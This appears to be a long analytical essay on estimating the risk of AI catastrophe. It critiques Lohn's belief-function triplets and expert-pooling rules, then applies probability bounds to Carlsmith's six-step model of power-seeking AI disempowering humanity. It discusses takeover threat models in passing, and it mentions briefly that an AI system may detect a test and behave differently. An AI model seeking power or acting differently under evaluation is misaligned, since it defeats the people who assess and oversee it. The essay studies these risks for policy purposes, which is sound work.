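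The experts state the same two figures in every row, yet the combined belief varies about tenfold and the plausibility ranges from 0.042 to 1. This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean instead of letting an analyst decide. The reliability also needs a justification. Lohn picked 30% for illustration. At 60%, Dempster's rule would give a range of 0.11 to 0.28, with an upper bound less than half the one at 30%.

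### Could sceptics and pessimists share a belief?

Lohn claims that the sceptical and concerned groups could have exactly the same belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 differ by a factor of 250. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe, but they would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

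Lohn says only that this is mathematically possible, and expects that the real groups had different values of C. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the groups' eight weeks of debate, supports that expectation. Real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would have moved the sceptics, but theoretical arguments usually did not. The concerned group relied more on such arguments, and is unlikely to have given them a weight as low as 0.0005.

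The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The first disagreement mainly concerns the case for catastrophe, and the second the case against it. Asking two more questions might have shown which disagreement mattered more.

The example also depends on how Lohn converts a triplet into a probability.

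### From three numbers to one

Lohn's formula is C/(C + N), which ignores I. Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, calls this the relative belief transform and credits it to Daniel. He lists it among several ways to turn a belief function into a single probability. Another is the pignistic probability, which Philippe Smets used for decisions. It splits I equally between the two outcomes, so the probability of catastrophe is C + I/2. A third divides the plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the plausibilities of both outcomes, which gives (C + I)/(1 + I).

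| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Pignistic | Normalised plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.625 | 0.57 |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lohn uses the first two triplets to show what an expert who says 25% might mean. In the first, the expert has almost no evidence either way. In the second, the expert may be stating a belief of 0.25 and calling it a probability. Applying Lohn's formula to the second triplet would give a probability of catastrophe of 1, although three quarters of the mass is ignorance.

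The 250-fold gap between the groups shrinks to a factor of 2 or less with either of the other methods. The groups can still have equal beliefs if both give pignistic probabilities, but their triplets have to change. Since the pignistic probability includes half the ignorance, a sceptic who says 0.001 can assign at most 0.002 to ignorance. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. The sceptics would then be claiming to know almost everything relevant to the question, which few of them would accept.

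If you have seen four faces of a 1,000-faced die, one with a star and three blank, your triplet for a star is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Lohn's formula extrapolates from the visible faces and gives 1/4. This is reasonable if the four faces are a fair sample of the rest, though four is a small sample. The imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2 would give bounds of 0.17 and 0.50.

The formula fails for testimony. If a witness who is reliable only 1% of the time reports that a tree fell on a car, the triplet is [0.01, 0, 0.99] and C/(C + N) is 1. If the same witness reports that no tree fell, the formula gives 0. With no witness, it gives 0/0. Expert opinion about AI is more like testimony than like a sample of faces, because the known arguments are not a random sample of all arguments.

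In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5 from a Bayesian perspective. But a uniform prior leads to a different formula. Cuzzolin cites Voorbraak's proof that combining a belief function with any probability distribution by Dempster's rule gives the same result as combining the function's normalised plausibilities with that distribution. With a prior of 0.5 for each outcome, the result is the normalised plausibility, which for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is about 0.50 rather than 0.25.

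The alternatives have problems too. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) points out that the pignistic method relies on the principle of indifference, although Smets denied it, so the partition problem returns. If an analyst divides catastrophe into misuse and loss of control, the pignistic probability in the running example rises from 0.22 to 0.29, and the normalised plausibility rises from 0.30 to 0.46. Lohn's formula, C/(C + N), has the advantage of staying at 0.03, as long as C is the total for both kinds of catastrophe.

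Cuzzolin's own proposal sets every outcome's probability at the same fraction of the way along its range. For a yes/no question this is the midpoint, so it matches the pignistic probability. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) adds four more methods, some of which give outcomes with little support lower probabilities than Smets's method does. Because there are so many conversions, it seems better to publish the triplet and ask experts for their probability separately, as Lohn mainly recommends.

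### Where the experts started

Lohn notes that when neither expert has any ignorance, Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' theorem, so 0.042 is also the Bayesian answer. That is true only if both experts started from a prior of 1/2. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the formula for other priors. Suppose both experts started from a probability of *π* and then saw separate evidence that is independent once we know whether the catastrophe happens. If their final odds are *o*₁ and *o*₂,

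combined odds = *o*₁*o*₂ (1 − *π*)/*π*.

Probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20 correspond to odds of 0.176 and 0.25, whose product is 0.044. With *π* = 1/2, the last factor is 1 and the combined probability is 0.042. Lowering *π* to 0.01 raises the factor to 99 and the combined probability to 0.81.

The two answers differ so much because a 15% estimate can reflect evidence for or against catastrophe, depending on the expert's prior. An expert who moves from 50% to 15% has seen evidence against catastrophe, so a second such expert lowers the combined probability, while a second expert who moves from 1% to 15% raises it, because both have seen strong evidence for catastrophe. Multiplying the odds without the correction counts the prior twice.

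This strengthens the case for asking about the evidence separately, but only if experts leave their priors out of C and N. A sceptic who thinks the world usually changes slowly could treat that belief as a prior or as evidence against catastrophe. If ten sceptics all treat it as evidence, Dempster's rule counts it ten times.

### Twenty experts who read the same papers

The error grows with the size of the panel. Suppose twenty experts each give catastrophe 0.15 and assign the rest to ignorance. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of

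1 − 0.85²⁰ = 0.96.

If they assign the remaining 85% to no catastrophe, the same rule gives a probability below one in a million billion. If each estimate is treated as 30% reliable, the rule gives a range of about 0.005 to 0.007. All three results come from twenty people who said "15%", and none is believable if those people formed their opinions from the same papers.

Lohn says that Dempster's and Yager's rules are both meant for independent assessments, but participants in both groups of the 2023 debate saw one another's forecasts and read background material during the project. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had also recommended the concerned experts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their peers would change their minds. The researchers think people mainly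 treat such a change as a sign of new information, but one person's forecast can still depend on another's.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish two extreme cases. If experts have different private evidence, the group has more evidence than any member, so when all of them reach 90% from a much lower prior, their combined probability should be above 90%. If the experts share all their evidence and only interpret it differently, a unanimous 90% should stay at 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities in the first case and taking their geometric average in the second. AI experts are somewhere in between, since a researcher at an AI company may have seen unpublished test results but has also read the public arguments.

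### Logarithmic pooling

Lohn suggests logarithmic (also called geometric) pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With two equally weighted experts, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds, so probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20 give a pooled probability of 0.17. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the result as the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence has the average strength of everyone's evidence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) reports that the method has performed very well on real-world data.

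Like taking the minimum of several possibilities, this method leaves twenty experts at 0.15 whether they copied one another or reached that figure independently.

Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to ordinary averaging partly because it is externally Bayesian. In the brief, this means that the order of combining experts doesn't matter, but the term usually means that pooling opinions and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986, *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*).

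For example, two experts might give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 before new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe. The logarithmic pool rises from 0.018 to 0.035, whether the analyst pools first or the experts update first. The ordinary average after the evidence is 0.22 if the analyst pools first and 0.20 if the experts update first.

Lohn's footnote compares two orders for combining three experts' estimates. One combines A and B, then adds C. The other combines A with C and B with C, then combines the two results. With equal weights at each step, both orders give C half the total weight and A and B a quarter each. This holds for both ordinary averaging and logarithmic pooling, so the test does not distinguish them. The footnote comes close to the standard definition only if C represents new evidence that A and B update on.

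The order of pooling and updating also matters when Lohn extends the method to triplets by taking the geometric average of each mass and rescaling. Suppose two experts have triplets of [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] and [0.4, 0.4, 0.2], and new evidence has the triplet [0.5, 0, 0.5]. The pooled belief in catastrophe is 0.63 if the experts update by Dempster's rule before the analyst pools their triplets, and 0.57 if the analyst pools first and then updates.

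Zeros in the triplets cause a worse problem. Suppose two experts both say 15%, but one assigns the remaining 85% to ignorance and the other assigns it to belief that no catastrophe will occur. Their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.15, 0.85, 0]. Only C is above zero in both, so the pooled triplet after rescaling is [1, 0, 0], which treats catastrophe as certain. This is another form of the two doctors' paradox. For ordinary probabilities, Dietrich and List avoid such results by allowing geometric pooling only when nobody gives any outcome a probability of zero. In Lohn's example, the triplets from the last two rows of the table contain no zeros and pool to a sensible [0.052, 0.248, 0.70].

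Even for ordinary probabilities, the pooled result can depend on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose the expert at 15% assigns 0.14 to misuse and 0.01 to loss of control, while the expert at 20% assigns 0.01 and 0.19. If the analyst pools all three outcomes, including no catastrophe, by geometric averaging and then adds up the two kinds of catastrophe, the total is 0.09. Pooling the experts' totals directly gives 0.17. Ordinary averaging gives 0.175 either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can both give the same result either way and be externally Bayesian. It also notes that some statisticians consider both requirements unnecessary, because a panel need not behave like a single person.

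The choice of method can change a decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging, logarithmic pooling and multiplying the odds all give results on the same side of 1/2 for any two forecasts. But the agency considering a pause needed to know only whether the probability was above 0.01. For forecasts of 0.001 and 0.25, averaging gives 0.13, logarithmic pooling gives 0.018 and multiplying the odds gives 0.0003, so the agency would pause under the first two methods and continue under the third.

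### What the brief leaves untested

Lohn acknowledges that the techniques can give varied and sometimes strange answers, and calls this an important shortcoming. Lohn also doesn't claim that triplets are more accurate than probabilities. They may be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what the expert says. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better, and advises policymakers to be as sceptical of experts' views on the strength of the evidence as of their probabilities.

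Lohn's brief suggests that high ignorance may produce alarming plausibilities that motivate stronger policies. This calls for caution, because a policymaker who hears only the plausibility of catastrophe may mistake a lack of knowledge for a sign of danger. In the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe has a plausibility of 0.997, but its absence has a plausibility of 0.999.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have put Lohn's questions to AI experts, and the brief seems to have received no detailed reply. The debate Harford described in October was still about single probabilities. Saeri and colleagues also reported probabilities in June, but they had collected the experts' answers before Lohn's brief came out.

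Climate research offers a partial precedent. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked experts for probability intervals on tipping points, and such intervals are equivalent to triplets. An interval from 0.1 to 0.6, for example, corresponds to [0.1, 0.4, 0.5]. Experts can evidently answer questions of this kind, but these experts were stating bounds on a probability. They might have given different numbers if asked to judge the strength of the evidence on each side.

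A study of AI experts would have to ask the same people for a probability, C and N for one precisely defined event, with the questions in random order. Lohn describes the 2023 question as one about extinction, but it also covered a collapse in which the population stayed below one million for at least a million years. If C was usually close to the stated probability and N was close to 1 minus that probability, the extra questions would add nothing. The triplets would contain new information if experts with the same probability reported very different ignorance and gave roughly the same answers when asked again a few weeks later.

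The researchers should also ask experts directly how plausible a catastrophe is and what fraction of the necessary information they have. Lohn suggests both questions as alternative ways to complete a triplet, so the answers should agree with the triplet. An expert who gives N as 0.3, for example, should rate the plausibility at 0.7. If many such experts answered 0.2, they would be using "plausible" in its everyday sense, and the word's familiarity, which Lohn considers an advantage, would cause errors. Comparing the triplets with the stated probabilities would also show whether experts treat ignorance as C/(C + N) implies, split it equally between the two outcomes, or do something else.

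The more ignorance experts report, the more their estimates should change when they learn something. A new study could test this with cruxes like those in the 2023 debate. It could check whether experts who report more ignorance expect to change their minds more, and then whether they do once the cruxes are resolved.

Harford points out that smaller losses from AI are observable and may be evidence about larger ones. Researchers could therefore collect triplets on whether incidents with modest damage will occur within a year or two, and test whether forecasts that use C, N and I are more accurate than forecasts made from the probabilities alone. Experts in a comparison group could each give a probability and grade their knowledge as weak, moderate or strong, since that is simpler and might work just as well. Each expert should also list the papers, experiments and private information behind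 their answers, because otherwise an analyst can't tell how much of the evidence the panel shares.

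## Bounds in step-by-step models of AI catastrophe

An analyst can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by dividing it into steps, asking experts for the probability of each one and multiplying the answers, much as nuclear engineers do for reactor accidents. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to AI.

### Six steps to disempowerment

Carlsmith's model covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make and carry out plans based on a realistic picture of what power would achieve. For such systems to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, all six steps in the model must happen. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. A group of superforecasters later did the same, and *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking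 AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers from May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.25 |
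| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 0.10. Before then, low and high guesses for the steps had given results from about 0.01 to 0.40, and Carlsmith's central estimate had varied between 0.01 and 0.10 "depending on my mood".

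The superforecasters' median answers for the six steps multiply to 0.002, but their median estimate for all six steps together was 0.01. Some of this fivefold gap may arise because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Carlsmith also warns of two biases that would lower the product. Forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and they may hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1, so every extra step lowers the result.

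The largest differences are in the last three steps. The sixth is partly a question of values, because it depends on how bad a future without human control would be. More evidence about AI could narrow the gap between the two figures for the fifth step, but it might have little effect on the gap for the sixth.

### Ranges instead of numbers

An assessor who can't defend exact figures might say only that each step has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, given the earlier ones. The bounds for all six steps are then

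0.3⁶ = 0.0007 and 0.8⁶ = 0.26.

The upper bound is 360 times the lower one. The assessor doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent, because each range is conditional on the earlier steps.

Ranges can also come from disagreement between sources. If the assessor takes the lower and the higher of the two figures in each row of the table, the bounds on the overall probability are 0.001 and 0.10. But neither bound uses a combination of figures found in either source. The lower bound combines Carlsmith's lower figures for the first three steps with the superforecasters' lower figures for the last three. An assessor who thinks one source or the other is right about every step should keep the two sets of figures separate, which gives bounds of 0.002 and 0.05.

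The number of steps still affects the result when an assessor uses bounds. If the same catastrophe is divided into three steps instead of six, and each step again has a range of 0.3 to 0.8, the result is 0.027 to 0.51. Carlsmith tried a three-step version as a check, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, and got about 0.05 again. An assessor can make a similar check with ranges. If each of the three longer steps combines two of the original six, and the assessor accepts all nine ranges, natural extension gives 0.027 to 0.26, with the lower bound coming from the three-step ranges and the upper bound from the six-step ranges.

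A product of probabilities cannot be larger than its smallest factor. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.05 as an upper bound for the fifth step must therefore put the probability of this whole route to catastrophe at 0.05 or less, whatever probabilities they give the other five steps. A sceptic can keep the total low by defending a low upper bound for one step, while a pessimist who wants a high lower bound on the total has to defend a high lower bound for each of the six steps.

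### When nobody knows how the steps are related

Suppose instead that six specialists each give a probability for a different step, without assuming that the other steps happen, and that all of them say 0.6. If the steps are independent, the probability of all six is 0.6⁶, or about 0.047. If they always occur together, it is 0.6. If they are related so that the six never all occur, it is 0.

The Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the limits for any *n* events with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*:

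max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all *n*) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*).

The six probabilities add up to 3.6, which is less than 5, so the lower bound is 0. If every specialist had said 0.95, the sum would be 5.7 and the bounds would be 0.70 and 0.95. If nothing is known about how the steps depend on each other, the lower bound is useful only when every step is very likely.

A modest judgement about dependence can narrow the range. If the earlier steps never make a later one less likely, the probability of all six is at least the 0.047 that independence would give, and at most 0.6. That judgement is plausible for some of Carlsmith's steps, since intense competition between companies could both strengthen the incentive to build powerful systems and shorten the time for testing them. But it may fail for the fifth step, the complete loss of human control, because a trillion dollars of damage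 might frighten governments into banning such systems, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

The same problem arises if forecasters are asked to assume that the earlier steps have happened but fail to do so. Their figures are then closer to unconditional probabilities, and multiplying them amounts to assuming that the steps are independent.

### Bates's simulated forecasts

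Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* represents uncertainty about the steps with probability distributions instead of bounds. Bates searched two online forums for step-by-step models with probabilities and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. He adapted the steps to ask about the risk once human-level AI exists, and used answers from 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

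Multiplying the average answer for each step gives 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each the product of six answers, one picked at random from the responses to each question. About half the forecasts were below 3%, about one in 20 was 50% or higher, and the geometric mean was 1.6%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that research should try to establish whether we do.

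The simulated forecasts are mostly low because high answers don't offset low ones when the probabilities are multiplied. If one step has a probability of 10%, the total can't exceed 10%, even if every other step is certain.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* accepts the arithmetic but rejects the reassuring conclusion. Suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. The product is 0.01 in a quarter of cases, 0.09 in half and 0.81 in a quarter. Its median is only 0.09, but its mean, which is what matters for a decision based on expected losses, is 0.25, the product of the two average probabilities of 0.5.

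The effect reverses when the model estimates the probability that safeguards succeed, so that more uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. If two safeguards must both succeed to prevent a catastrophe, and each has the same uncertain probability of success, the median probability of catastrophe is 0.91. This is relevant to the complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem may bias estimates downwards. Some other reviewers left steps blank because they were reluctant to accept the division at all.

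Bates's method also mixes one person's answer to the first question with another person's answer to the second, which removes any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic throughout. The mean of a product is

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where the covariance is positive if high values of *x* tend to come with high values of *y*. In the two-step example, if both probabilities are 0.1 or both are 0.9, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. *A Model-based Approach* concedes that the covariances are probably not zero, but it leaves them out as well.

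Bounds stay consistent when the question is reversed. A range of 0.0007 to 0.26 for catastrophe always means 0.74 to 0.9993 for no catastrophe, however an analyst frames the steps. But bounds don't show which part of the range is more likely, so an assessor who uses them can't report, as Bates can, that half the simulated forecasts are below 3%. That extra detail comes from combining the respondents' answers at random, not from anything known about AI.

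### Routes that nobody listed

Carlsmith describes the product of the six steps' probabilities as a lower bound, because AI could take power without all six being true. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but admits that the amount is unprincipled.

If an assessor knows nothing about the other routes, the bounds on the probability of a catastrophe of any kind are 0.0007 and 1. The lower bound is the lowest probability of the six-step route alone, so it holds even if the list of routes is incomplete. The upper bound is 1 because, under the distribution that gives the six-step route a probability of 0.0007, catastrophes by other routes could account for the remaining 0.9993.

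*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Lohn co-authored, reports the same difficulty across the field. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the paper notes that many current models may in effect give lower bounds, because analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound is good enough for finding the most dangerous known routes, but a government that wants to know whether a system is below a risk limit needs an upper bound.

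They also find that most models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45, so estimating every relationship soon becomes impractical. The Fréchet bounds would let an analyst leave the relationships unspecified, but the resulting range would be wider.

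Jackson and colleagues call for methods of judging whether a result is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound, but they don't construct any bounds. Both approaches they compare use probabilities. One fits distributions to experts' answers about each stage of an attack and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. The other uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

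Ranges play a larger part in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Assessors using its method go through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and ask how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features of a system that could cause them. They then place each scenario's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, a practice that Wisakanto and colleagues compare to engineers' use of probability bounds.

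The bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when combined. If a scenario has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and would kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 10 and 1,000. If ten scenarios are in the same probability band and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that at least one happens is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and that range excludes any scenario not on the list.

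In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to lengthen the list. They borrow from an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a terrorist attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. They propose that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. The cycle then repeats. In one story, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spread it on the New York subway.

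Each round moves some events from the unimagined to the imagined. The proposal uses probability distributions throughout. It models catastrophes as arriving at random at some average rate, each causing a loss of random size. If the underwriters expect a certain kind of attack once in 100 years and an average loss of $50 billion, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues hope that pricing the stories will restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency. Whether it will is uncertain, because added details can make a story more convincing even though they make it less probable.

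Even many rounds of this process would leave some events unimagined, and underwriters can't price those. Philippe Smets interpreted mass on the empty set as a sign that an outcome may be missing, but the mass is not an estimate of how probable that outcome is.

### Why methods for brackets and ice sheets do not transfer easily

The engineer with an untested alloy knew that the bracket fails when the load exceeds its strength, but researchers have no such agreed rule for AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions the reasoning behind Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, which relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad grants that this may be true but denies that it shows AI systems would seize power. Money is useful for most people's goals too, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also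 care about others and about the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, one would have to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad also argues that alarming examples of AI systems with the wrong goals mostly come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, the language model GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right action in conversation and still act differently when pursuing a task on its own.

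Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for power-seeking fail, without claiming that power-seeking won't happen. An assessor who finds this persuasive should therefore lower the lower bounds for steps three and four, perhaps to 0, but has little reason to change the upper bounds. Lowering them to 0 changes the range for all six steps from 0.0007–0.26 to 0–0.26. An assessor using a single probability would have to lower it, but the argument doesn't determine by how much.

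Engineers and doctors also know roughly what can go wrong. A new drug may damage the liver more often than expected, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. Wisakanto and colleagues add that power grids consist of parts with known failure rates, while nobody can break a modern AI system into such parts. They compare an AI system to a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

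Testing helps less for an AI system than it does for a bracket. If testers get the system to do something dangerous, they establish that it can, which may raise the lower bound on that capability a long way. If they fail, the upper bound barely falls, because they may not have found the right instructions, or the system may have detected the test and behaved differently.

Climate scientists had decades to narrow their range for climate sensitivity, which stayed essentially the same during that time. AI systems and the defences against them can change within months. Jackson and colleagues therefore want analysts to revise a model on fixed dates and also whenever something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new type of attack.

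Publishing an estimate of AI risk can also change the risk, whereas announcing an asteroid's path doesn't alter it. A frightening estimate may lead to laws that make it wrong, and a reassuring one may lead companies to take less care. Climate scientists face the same problem because governments can respond to projections by cutting emissions, so they give separate projections for different levels of emissions. An AI risk assessor might likewise report a range of 0.02 to 0.42 if governments do nothing and 0.01 to 0.15 if they require certain safeguards (these figures are invented). Such a pair of ranges can remain correct whatever governments choose.

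### One well-measured step

Bounds are most informative for harms that are near-term, narrowly defined and made up of steps that researchers can measure. One such harm is a cyberattack that novices carry out in the coming year using a particular AI system and that costs more than $1 billion. AI developers already run uplift studies, in which they compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system.

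Suppose that in one such study 12 of 200 novices break into a realistic copy of a company's network. The imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2 then puts the next novice's probability of success between 0.059 and 0.069. In a second study, 5 of 250 novices who start inside the network reach its most important controls, so the bounds for that step are 0.020 and 0.028. Nobody has measured how often reaching the controls leads to losses above $1 billion, so the bounds for this last step are 0 and 1.

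Even if the analyst knows nothing about the last step, the probability that one attempt succeeds is then between 0 and 0.069 × 0.028, or about 0.002. If at most ten novices try during the year, the probability that any of them succeeds is at most 0.02, whether or not their attempts are related.

The bound holds only if the study participants resemble real attackers and the copied network resembles real ones. The limit of ten attempts needs separate evidence, because with 500 attempts the upper bound would be close to 1. The bound also doesn't cover expert attackers, and it no longer applies once a more capable system appears. Still, someone who doubts it can name the measurement that would change it, whereas no one knows what study could provide a comparable figure for Carlsmith's fifth step.

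Bounds can also help compare safeguards when the total risk is almost unknown. If a safeguard halves the probability of one step and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the probability of the whole sequence, whether that was 0.0007 or 0.26. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that several models may give very different estimates of expected damage but all rank one safeguard above another, which may be enough to make a decision. This comparison fails if attackers respond to the safeguard by switching to another route.

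### A range that crosses the limit

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press account of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, reports that five of the 24 risks stayed above the 10% limit for an intolerable risk even when the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards. Averages like these always put a risk either above or below the limit.

Bounds add a third case, in which the limit falls between the lower and upper bounds, as in the running example. A general decision rule such as gamma-maximin could settle this case, but a regulator usually settles it by deciding who has to prove what.

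One option is to require the developer to show that the upper bound is below the limit. Aviation works roughly this way. Wisakanto and colleagues cite requirements that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft makers can meet such a standard because they know their components well. The developer of a general-purpose AI system can't rule out routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed, so its upper bound for catastrophe of any kind stays near 1. Applied literally, the rule would prohibit every such system, whether the limit was 10% or 50%.

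The other option is to allow a system unless the regulator can show that the lower bound is above the limit. For an unprecedented event, the lower bound is usually close to 0, so the regulator would almost never succeed. The choice between the two rules therefore matters far more than whether the limit is 5% or 10%. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies' own safety policies on similar grounds, because the policies treat building larger systems as the default and don't require companies to justify it.

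Requiring developers to prove safety also gives them a reason to pay for research that narrows the range, whereas letting them proceed until someone proves danger can reward them for leaving it wide. Developers also have the best access to their systems and usage records. These are good reasons to give them most of the burden of proof. Some workshop participants similarly proposed that developers produce the basic risk models and that outside evaluators check and challenge them. The participants also warned against letting one organisation both advise a developer and audit it.

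A workable version must limit what the developer has to prove. A regulator could name specific routes, such as the novice cyberattack, and require an upper bound for each. For unlisted routes, it could require gradual release and monitoring, and let approvals lapse when capabilities change. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, leaves much of this open. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law addresses events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and asks developers to define their own thresholds for such risks.

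A regulator who asks for a single probability also assigns the burden of proof, but less visibly. In the running example, an analyst could report either 0.03 or 0.22 from the same evidence, depending on how they treat the uncommitted 0.40. The developer may proceed at 0.03 but has to stop at 0.22.
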